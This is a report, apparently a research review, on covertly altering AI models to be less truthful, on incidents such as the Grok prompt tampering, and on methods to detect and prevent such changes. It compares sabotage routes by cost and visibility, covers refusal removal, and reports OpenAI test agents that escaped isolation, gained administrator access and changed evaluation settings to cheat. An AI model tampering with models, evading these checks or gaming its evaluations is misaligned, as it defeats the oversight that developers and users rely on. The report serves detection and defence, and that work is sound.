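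Prompts alone often made models lie in the MASK tests, though a model trained to be honest might resist an instruction to deceive more than an instruction to include a topic such as baseball. In Huan and colleagues' sales experiment, steering was mostly no better than changing the prompt. Outsiders can also use prompts to affect a model's stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that making small changes to a prompt, or adding a computer-generated string, can make a model state lower confidence.

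Anyone who controls a product's system prompt can therefore do a lot of harm without technical skill, as unauthorised changes to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok have shown. This method's weakness is that the instruction is ordinary text, which a colleague can read and understand.

### How the routes compare

The table compares the four main ways to make a model less truthful, using the results above and results from the steering and weight-editing experiments.

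| | Steering | Weight edits | Fine-tuning | Hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | From 50 prompts to a few hundred | The same for refusal; one statement for a fact | From 10 examples to 40,000 documents | None |
| Computing | Up to about an hour to find a direction | Under $5 to remove refusal from a model with 70 billion weights | From 20 cents to 150 processor hours or more | Almost none |
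| Skill | Programming, and trial and error with each model | One command to remove refusal; more for other edits | Standard tools, but someone must write or generate examples | Writing instructions |
| Precision | Adjustable strength and timing; poor control over subject | One behaviour or fact, altered permanently | Can target a subject or trigger, but may spread | Can target a subject, but the model may back down when challenged |
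| Side effects | Weaker refusal; garbled text if too strong | Slightly lower truthfulness; edited facts may conflict with other knowledge | Weaker refusal, worse calibration, sometimes wider misbehaviour | Few on unrelated subjects |
| Traces | Extra code or files; weights unchanged | Changed weights | Changed weights and a fingerprint in the activations | Readable text; weights unchanged |

Removing refusals is one kind of alteration that interpretability has made noticeably easier. 10a Labs found that, among people who publish uncensored models, 49 per cent of those who used the abliteration program Heretic stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning. Some of this difference may come from Heretic's convenience, and the program's current default method no longer relies on a refusal direction.

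Steering's clearest advantage for making a model less truthful is in changing its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar found that the direction for stated confidence is almost at right angles to the one that indicates whether the model is correct, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Someone can therefore raise or lower stated confidence by a chosen amount with little direct effect on the other direction, which ordinary fine-tuning does not offer. However, a person who controls the serving software could have a program replace "60 per cent" with "95 per cent" in the finished answer. Steering would add more when the model expresses doubt in its wording, where simple replacement would be clumsy.

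Steering also doesn't show up in checks of the weights or the prompt, but it does show up in a review of the code that runs the model. It might even be more conspicuous there than other changes, since few products have a legitimate reason to alter activations.

For the other aims, interpretability currently gives an attacker little or no advantage. Fine-tuning is better at making a model believe a false claim, stop abstaining, or misbehave only under a trigger. Researchers have also used it to make leading commercial models of the time broadly misaligned. A customer without access to a model's internals may be able to fine-tune it but can't steer it unless the provider offers a steering interface.

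The ranking is less certain for lying than for false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested prompting, editing and fine-tuning on the same claims in the same model, but the studies of dishonesty used different models, prompts and measures. A direct comparison would establish one model's beliefs, apply each of the four methods to it, and count how often it then contradicted those beliefs when a user simply asked a question.

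## Unauthorised changes, leaks and break-ins at AI companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that insiders changed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok without permission twice in 2025. Grok is widely used and answers questions on the social network X. Both changes were to the system prompt, and neither involved editing the model's weights or steering it.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users discovered that its prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, it appeared when a user asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when deciding who spread the most disinformation on X. VentureBeat attributes screenshots of the instruction to a user known as Wyatt Walls, who also got Grok to disregard it briefly and criticise both men.

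Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed the change on an employee who had thought it would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Grok 3 was so new that the instruction can't have affected it for much more than a week. xAI is not known to have added any safeguards at that point. Its prompts were supposedly open for users to read, but The Decoder (2025) noted that this one instructed Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to stop the text from appearing in answers by accident.

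The second change was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, and got a short answer followed by a tirade on South Africa. When another asked why Grok was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss South Africa, according to an account carried by SpaceDaily.

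xAI did not comment for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. It then said that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts, but did not name the person responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports its promise of further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and published its system prompts on GitHub.

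The full effects of the altered instruction were unclear even after it was identified. Grok also questioned the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not at first say whether the change was responsible (The Decoder, 2025). The company later attributed that answer to the same change.

The claim that the changes were unauthorised comes from xAI alone. Platformer notes that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. If they had ordered either change, it would have misled users just as much, but it would not have been insider sabotage of the company. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, and that users complained its answers had shifted to the right. This time the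 instruction was published, so users did not have to extract it from the chatbot.

### Whether steering would have delayed discovery

A model reads its system prompt as text, just as it reads the user's question, so it can repeat the prompt to a user even when instructed not to. Steering changes the model's activations without adding any text, so it leaves no written instruction for the model to repeat. A steered model may still sometimes sense that something is wrong, since researchers have found that models can report some concepts inserted into their activations.

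The February change would probably have taken longer to expose if it had been made by steering. Users might have noticed that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump, but there would have been no incriminating sentence for them to obtain by asking Grok. xAI could have attributed the difference to chance, new search results or ordinary training.

However, steering probably could not have produced that change. The instruction made Grok ignore sources that made a specific claim about two people, without changing its other answers. In experiments, steering has given much poorer control over subject matter. A direction that made Grok more favourable to Musk in general might have been easier to find, but it would have affected more answers and given users more chances to notice.

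In May, users would have noticed the change about as quickly if it had been made by steering, because they noticed it from the model's answers. In 2024, Anthropic showed what steering can look like when it let the public try "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge strongly amplified. The model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic announced the change, so nobody was deceived, but users would almost certainly have noticed it anyway.

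Steering might have delayed the explanation, though. Grok could not have told users that its creators had instructed it to discuss South Africa, and engineers would have found nothing unusual in the prompt. They would have had to examine the software that runs the model, where they could have seen the added code.

Not all of the safeguards xAI announced in May would work against steering. Publishing the prompt and reviewing changes to it would not reveal a change made elsewhere in the system. The monitoring team would have a better chance of detecting one because it looks at answers, but it would be more likely to notice a tirade about South Africa than answers that sound slightly more confident.

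### Weights that left their developers' control

The best-known leaks of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files for public download on the message board 4chan. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run or alter the models without Meta's approval.

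In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Other users suspected from its answers that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

Both leaks made misuse possible, but neither changed the models that Meta and Mistral were running. The Mistral leak also created an opportunity for sabotage, because people who downloaded the model had to trust an anonymous uploader and Mistral had not published an original to compare it with. Nothing in Mensch's account suggests that the uploader had made the model less truthful, but most users would have had no way to check.

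Some attempts to obtain AI companies' secrets have been more deliberate. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. That October, OpenAI disclosed that hackers had tried to phish its employees (Fortune, 2024).

Outsiders have also used a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, members of an online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had shared with only a few organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they combined the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor with details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. The group could prompt the model, but that would not have let them steer it or edit its weights.

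### A hidden recorder and a break-in through business software

Two incidents in October 2026 showed how close an insider or intruder can get to a leading AI company's secrets without reaching its models.

On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. It concluded that an employee had planted the device a few days earlier, and the authorities arrested one of its engineers on 9 October. The criminal complaint, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that cameras recorded the engineer about six times in September near the room, which the engineer was not authorised to use, and that a camera added later recorded the engineer checking behind the television.

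The engineer is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. The complaint does not explain why the engineer wanted them. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November 2026 report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, this was espionage by an employee with an ordinary job, not an attempt to alter a model.

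Later that month, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. It had been testing them under a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

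Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of these systems but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business software. This would suggest that Anthropic protected its own software better than the products it bought from others, but the claim comes from the company under attack.

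Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. That wording doesn't make clear how much the monitoring missed. Reading internal messages doesn't let an intruder change a model, though it might help them find out who can. To sabotage the model that customers use, they would still need write access to the weights or the serving software.

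ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected. As far as is known, the intern did not use any interpretability tool.

### AI agents as insiders

An insider can also be an AI agent. AI companies run many agents on their own computers, and some have exceeded their permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to a group of computers that supported the company's research.

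OpenAI gave more detail in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). The company said that on 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

Changing evaluation settings is a different threat from changing a model. Developers rely on evaluations to check whether a model has become less honest or less safe, so an insider who could alter the evaluations might be able to hide such a change without making the model itself look normal. There is no evidence that these agents were trying to do that. OpenAI concluded that they were mainly trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, and said that the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

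An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover the agents' misbehaviour, nearly ten weeks after the first message on their improvised message board, on 12 May. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise its significance. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. In a later trial, the monitors flagged the activity effectively, and OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

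Outside investigators examined only part of this. Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour, but Redwood mostly had data from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that date. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its broader inquiry, but the public account of what the agents did inside the company comes mainly from OpenAI.

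### How much the lack of known cases shows

None of these incidents involved someone secretly altering features or directions inside a model that customers were using. The more likely such sabotage is to become public, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone thinks there is a probability p that it has happened. Let d be the probability that it would have been detected and disclosed by now if it had. If no case has become public, the probability becomes

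p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 10 per cent, the probability falls to about 1 per cent when d is 90 per cent, but only to about 9 per cent when d is 10 per cent. In the second case, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured d for this kind of sabotage.

For a crude change to a popular chatbot, d is probably high. Millions of people use such products, and Grok's answers about South Africa were public on X, where users could compare them. It is therefore unlikely that anyone has steered a major chatbot into ranting about a chosen subject without the public noticing something was wrong, although the public might not have learned the cause.

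d could be much lower if the change only slightly increased expressed confidence or reduced abstention. Individual users would see only an answer that turned out to be wrong, which also happens with unaltered models. The developer might notice a change in its statistics but attribute it to a recent update. If it discovered sabotage, it might prefer not to publicise it.

Other recent break-ins went unnoticed until someone looked for them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into real companies on three occasions. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had discovered this before the week of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three affected organisations said they had not previously detected the activity.

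A similar review would be harder for steering that had since been switched off. A company can search old prompts and answers, but it is unlikely to have kept the activations, because even a model as small as Qwen3-4B produces 92,160 activation values for every token. Investigators might still find the change in records of the software running at the time, if the company had kept those records and the saboteur had not been able to alter them.

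Such sabotage has probably been rare so far, because people who wanted to change a chatbot's answers had easier methods. Both changes to Grok needed only a few sentences of text, and whoever made them did not have to find a direction, choose a steering strength or modify the software that runs the model. This is a better reason to think sabotage has been rare than the lack of known cases, but it may weaken if companies guard their prompts more closely or if AI agents make the technical work easier.

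## Detecting that a model has been altered

Someone who suspects tampering with a model can test its answers, compare it with a trusted copy, measure its activations or have an auditor search for hidden behaviour. Whether each method would work depends on how the saboteur changed the model and how much access the investigator has. Most also require a record of how the model behaved before the change.

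### Counting guesses separately from abstentions

An accuracy score can hide extra wrong answers, so a tester has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), does this. The company argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers give models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

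The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining costs nothing. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Right answers don't count towards this rate, so it shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

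Leading models differ greatly on this measure. The table shows October figures for three of them from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), converted to answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
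| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |

The counts for Opus follow from its net score of 48 and add up to 99 because of rounding. Opus answers the most questions correctly but also gives about eight times as many wrong answers as Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed even more often at maximum effort, at a rate of 59 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

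If someone altered Argon so that it guessed as often as Opus, its guessing rate would still look normal for a leading model. An outsider could detect the change only by comparing that rate with one measured on the unaltered Argon.

The baseline also has to come from the same version and settings. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50 per cent, so an ordinary update raised OpenAI's figure by nine points. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent at high effort but 4 per cent at medium. A customer who found a difference this large would first have to rule out an update or a changed setting.

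Different tests can give very different hallucination rates for the same model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent a few hours later. On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate was 50 per cent. Scores from two versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable either. Most models have lower net scores on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

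### How many questions would reveal a change

Suppose a tester puts the same number of questions to the original model and to the copy in use. The tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real change. The number of responses needed from each copy is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p is the original's hallucination rate, q is the altered copy's rate, and 7.85 follows from the two error rates the tester accepts. The table applies this formula to the four models.

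| Original rate (%) | Responses to reveal a 5-point rise | Responses to reveal a 20-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 380 | 43 |
| 11 | 730 | 61 |
| 50 | 1,560 | 90 |
| 59 | 1,480 | 80 |

A small change in how often a model guesses is much harder to detect than a large one, but it is easier to detect in a model that rarely guesses. The guessing rate counts only responses that are not correct. Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 per cent of AA-Omniscience right, so a tester would need around 4,500 questions to detect a 5-point rise and 260 for a 20-point rise. Artificial Analysis' earlier version of the benchmark had 6,000 questions. A tester would need fewer questions if they were about invented people and places, because these have no correct answer and every response counts.

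This method would easily detect the largest effects in the steering experiments. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 28 to 7 per cent. Asking each copy about 50 questions would usually reveal a change of that size.

The tester can also use fewer questions by comparing the two copies' responses to each one, because the tester can then ignore the questions on which the copies behave alike. Suppose 7 per cent of responses change from abstention to a guess, and 2 per cent change the other way by chance. About 280 questions would be enough to reveal the net change of five points.

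A company that ran such a test every day, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would get about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce this to about one every three years, but each test would then need just over twice as many questions.

A tester can also detect changes in stated confidence by asking both copies how sure they are of the same answers. If the difference between the copies' ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average rise of five points would take about 126 questions, and detecting a rise of 20 would take about ten. The tester needs to know the right answers only to establish that the new confidence is misleading, by checking whether it matches how often the copy is right.

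Behavioural tests work the same way whether the saboteur used steering, a weight edit, fine-tuning or a hidden prompt. This makes them the most general way to detect tampering, but they can't identify the cause. They are also most sensitive to changes that affect many subjects, so they would probably miss a single false fact like the one in PoisonGPT.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Comparing the hash, or digital fingerprint, of a model's weight file with the original's detects changed weights much more reliably than questioning the model does. But it can't detect a rewritten system prompt or steering applied while the model runs. A company can also hash its prompts, steering vectors and serving software, but it needs a complete list of what should be running. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can't compute its hash.

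People who use a model through a commercial service can check whether it has been altered by comparing its answers with those of a copy they trust. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) does this for six open-weight models. The company ran each model on its own computers as a reference, then gave the same tests to commercial services offering these models. Of the 103 services, 24 scored below the reference by a statistically significant margin.

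Such differences can have ordinary causes. To save time and money, providers compress weights, write their own low-level code and limit the length of answers, and they sometimes introduce bugs. Nearly a quarter of services did worse than the reference, so a poor result alone is very weak evidence of sabotage.

A good result on the index offers little reassurance either. The index tests tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, but not abstention or stated confidence. The 95 per cent interval around a combined score averages about ±4.3 points, so the index may miss small losses.

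A more sensitive identity test is to send one prompt many times to both the service and the reference copy and compare how often each kind of reply comes back. Suppose the reference copy abstains in 30 per cent of its replies and the service in only 10 per cent. About 60 replies from each would usually reveal the difference. The test can detect steering as well as edited weights, but compression may also cause a difference. Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can compare the service only with its own earlier replies.

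The company that runs the model can also verify inference, which means checking that recorded answers came from the approved weights, prompt and software. It saves a random sample of requests and answers, then reruns the requests on a separate, trusted machine. A steering vector in the live system would make the two runs differ, even though the weight files match.

The size of the sample matters if the alteration affects only some requests. If it affects a share f of them, the probability that k randomly chosen requests include none of them is

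(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of requests are affected and the company samples 300 at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected request. It would still have to recognise the difference, which is not trivial because models often generate words partly at random and different processors round numbers slightly differently. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to each word works better than comparing the words. The company also has to protect the records from the people who run the live system.

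### Training a model to notice steering

The most direct way to detect steering is to examine a model's activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models could detect steering in their own activations. They fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, which concept it represented. The vectors covered 500 concepts. Some training examples had no vector or a random one, and others had a prompt that suggested the wrong concept, so the models could not succeed by guessing from the text.

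They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Before training, no model reported more than about 8 per cent of the vectors. After training, the best, Qwen2.5 32B, reported 95.5 per cent and named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time. The worst, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3 per cent.

None of the trained models gave a false alarm in the main test, but that test had only 125 trials without a vector, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.4 per cent. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms a day in a service with a million daily conversations. In another experiment that varied which token received the vector, Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms in 4 to 6 per cent of trials without a vector.

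Weak steering was hard to detect. Gemma reported almost no vectors at half the standard strength, 56 per cent at the standard strength and 94 per cent at twice the standard. The models had learned to recognise vectors that resembled those in their training, not unusual activations in general. A model's report that nothing is wrong is therefore only limited evidence that it has not been altered. The tests used vectors for concepts, so they do not show whether a model would detect a change to its confidence or honesty.

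Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions. The table shows how often the models gave that wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Vectors reported after training (%) | Wrong answer before training (%) | Wrong answer after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
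| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

Training made every model easier to steer, partly because strong steering often garbled the untrained models' answers. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead, which made sabotage harder for users to notice.

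The training had other drawbacks. Even without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after the training, up from 1 per cent. Gemma's score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on MMLU and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on GSM8K. Applying the training at 70 per cent of its full strength brought these scores back up to 67.0 and 66.5 per cent respectively, but reduced detection from 95 to 77 per cent. The Qwen models lost less ability than Gemma.

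A model that can report when it is being steered would be useful to customers, who could ask it in a chat window without access to its activations. But no developer is likely to accept these losses in a product. For now, measuring activations from outside the model looks more practical.

### Whether a small edit would stand out

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that steering almost always puts a model into a state that no prompt could produce. The number of possible prompts is enormous but countable, and each one produces a particular set of activations. These are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the activation away from its point, and the chance that it lands exactly on another one is zero. The proof also covers vectors computed by subtracting average activations, the method used in most of the studies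 of refusal and abstention.

The researchers illustrated the result on three models with at most about a billion weights, using vectors that suppress refusal or make the model act maliciously. An existing algorithm can work out a prompt from the activations it produces by trying every token at each position. It recovered every prompt from the unsteered activations, but failed at the first token whenever the model was steered. When the researchers instead took the nearest match at each position, they usually got back the original prompt. The activations of a steered model therefore don't look like those of a model reading some other text.

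If a model's activations differ from every state that a prompt can produce, an unusual prompt can't be the cause. But the theorem concerns only exact matches, and it would hold even for an added vector too small to affect any answer. Mishra and colleagues left near matches to future work. Their proof also covers only added vectors, not edited weights, and it assumes exact arithmetic, although a test on a heavily compressed model gave similar results.

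An inspector with a trusted copy of the model has an easier task because they don't need to search through possible prompts. They can run the recorded prompt on the trusted copy and subtract its activations from those of the model under inspection. Kumaran and colleagues steered with vectors at most 6 per cent as long as the activation. Steering of that maximum size should be visible, because the rounding error in a common 16-bit format is at most about 0.4 per cent for each number, although errors accumulate from layer to layer. The same comparison would reveal a value copied from another question, which an inspector would miss by only checking whether values fall within their natural range.

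Without a trusted copy, the inspector has to rely on how much activations usually vary. Fonseca Rivera and Africa give a formula for how clearly a steering vector v at strength α stands out, assuming that this variation follows a bell curve:

signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ describes how activations normally vary between prompts. If they vary independently and by the same amount in every direction, the ratio is the size of the shift divided by that amount.

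Suppose steering shifts the projection by half its usual standard deviation. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would flag only about 13 per cent of steered activations. If the inspector averages the projections from 100 unrelated prompts, the same shift equals five standard deviations of the average, because the variation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The test would then almost never miss the shift.

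A small edit that is always on may therefore show up clearly only when the inspector looks across many conversations. But the inspector has to know which direction to measure and how values along it varied before the change. A shift in what users ask about could also move the average value. If the inspector reads features through a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder needs checking too, because an altered decoder can change the model's answers while the feature values look normal.

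### Audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor often doesn't know what has changed, or whether anything has. Researchers study this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and having someone else look for it. AuditBench, for example, fine-tunes models to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent then investigates each model with a set of tools.

Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator the honesty vector they had extracted from the original Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how often the investigator found the hidden behaviour in two groups of altered models, which differed in how they had learned to conceal it.

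| Investigator's steering tool | Hidden behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42 to 44 |
| Honesty steering from the original benchmark | 35 to 39 |
| Honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues | 83 to 91 |

This is some of the best evidence that tools from this research help defenders. Steering towards honesty roughly doubled the success rate, and the vector worked on models whose weights had changed since the researchers extracted it. The vector's quality mattered a great deal, because the benchmark's own honesty steering did no better than having no steering tool. Herbster and colleagues put the chance that such a vector survives realistic fine-tuning at only about 60 per cent.

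The investigator needs access to the model's activations, so a customer could not run this kind of audit through an ordinary chat window. The method also seems best suited to alterations that the model can describe. A model with a secret goal may disclose it when steered towards honesty, but a model that merely sounds too sure of itself may have nothing to disclose. Comparing its stated confidence with the original model's would be a more promising test.

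Theory and experiment both set limits on what testing can find, so a clean audit makes an alteration less likely without ruling it out.

A positive finding also needs care, because the success rates come from models that all had hidden alterations and do not show how often an investigator would wrongly flag an unaltered model. Suppose an audit detects 87 per cent of altered models, wrongly flags 5 per cent of unaltered ones, and one model in 100 has a hidden alteration. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 87 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged models would have been altered. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an auditor who finds something suspicious should confirm it by comparing the weights with the original or re-running recorded requests.

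## Protecting weights, components and steering controls, and the dispute over publication

Testing can reveal that someone has altered a model, but often only after people have relied on its answers. Developers can also make models harder to alter, and the right safeguard depends on who might try. Approval rules can stop an employee from changing a live product, but only the model's training can hinder an outsider who has downloaded the weights.

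| Actor | Main safeguard | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or intruder | Two people must approve each change; separate logs | Collusion, a stolen account, an order from management |
| Supplier of a component | Signed files | A dishonest supplier, or poisoned source material |
| Thief of weights | Security against copying | A better-resourced attacker |
| Anyone with an open-weight model | Training that makes refusal hard to remove | Fine-tuning and attacks that adapt to the defence |

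### Controlling who can change a running model

A thief needs to read a company's weights, while a saboteur needs to replace them or change the prompt or software around them. A company therefore has to control read and write access separately.

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second employee approves it. This would probably have stopped the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt, if xAI is right that the employee responsible had asked nobody to confirm it. The May change bypassed an existing review process, so a written rule is not enough. The servers that run the model should block any weights, prompt or vector without two recorded approvals.

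Steering settings need the same protection as the rest of the production code. They consist of a vector, the layers it applies to, a strength and perhaps a condition that switches it on. A vector for Qwen3-4B is only about 5 kilobytes in a 16-bit format. If engineers can change such a file without review, they can alter the model's behavior more easily than by changing strictly protected weights.

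Changes to steering are also harder to review than changes to prompts. Reviewers can read a new system prompt, but they can't tell what a steering vector does by looking at its 2,560 numbers, and reversing the vector's sign can reverse its effect. A request to change the steering should therefore come with tests of abstention, calibration, honesty and refusal before and after the change, run by someone other than the person who proposed it.

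Investigators can use logs to find out who changed what, but only if the company stores them where people who can change the serving system can't edit them. The restriction has to cover AI agents too, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its research computers in July 2026.

These controls protect a company from its employees and from intruders. They don't protect users from a company whose managers order the change.

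### What a signature proves

A supplier can sign a file by computing its hash and using a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key holder signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. This works for weights, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but none of the eight steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited offered this check.

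A valid signature doesn't show that the supplier is honest. Yan and colleagues' vector, which made models safer but also promoted a brand, would pass the check if its maker had signed it. So would an SAE whose maker had altered the decoder before signing. An honest supplier can also unknowingly sign a harmful vector, for instance one computed from example texts that someone else had tampered with.

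Compressed copies need their own signatures, and a volunteer's signature shows only who compressed the model. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing and signing compressed copies themselves.

Signatures also can't show customers what a remote service is running, and they don't replace testing a vector for side effects.

### Preventing theft of the weights

RAND's 2024 report remains the usual reference for protecting weights. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, and defines five security levels.

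| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

Level 5 is extremely demanding because such agencies may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. Its stated aim is only security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

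Only some measures against theft also hinder sabotage. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Requiring two people also makes it harder to tamper with the weights. The limit on outgoing data slows theft because a model with 70 billion weights occupies about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but it does not stop an insider from bringing in a 5-kilobyte steering vector.

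### Training open-weight models to keep refusing

A company that hosts a model can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw access. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that none of this is possible once people have the weights. Researchers have therefore tried to train models whose refusals survive an attack. Three recent defences specifically target attempts to remove the refusal direction.

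*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the attack during training. ART computes a refusal direction at every layer, finds the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely, and removes it. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model becomes less likely to give those answers, and repeats the process.

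*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal mechanism alone and misleads the attacker about where it is. The method rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal signal. An attacker who looks for refusal by subtracting average activations then finds and removes mostly the decoy. The defence takes about two minutes on one processor for each configuration tried.

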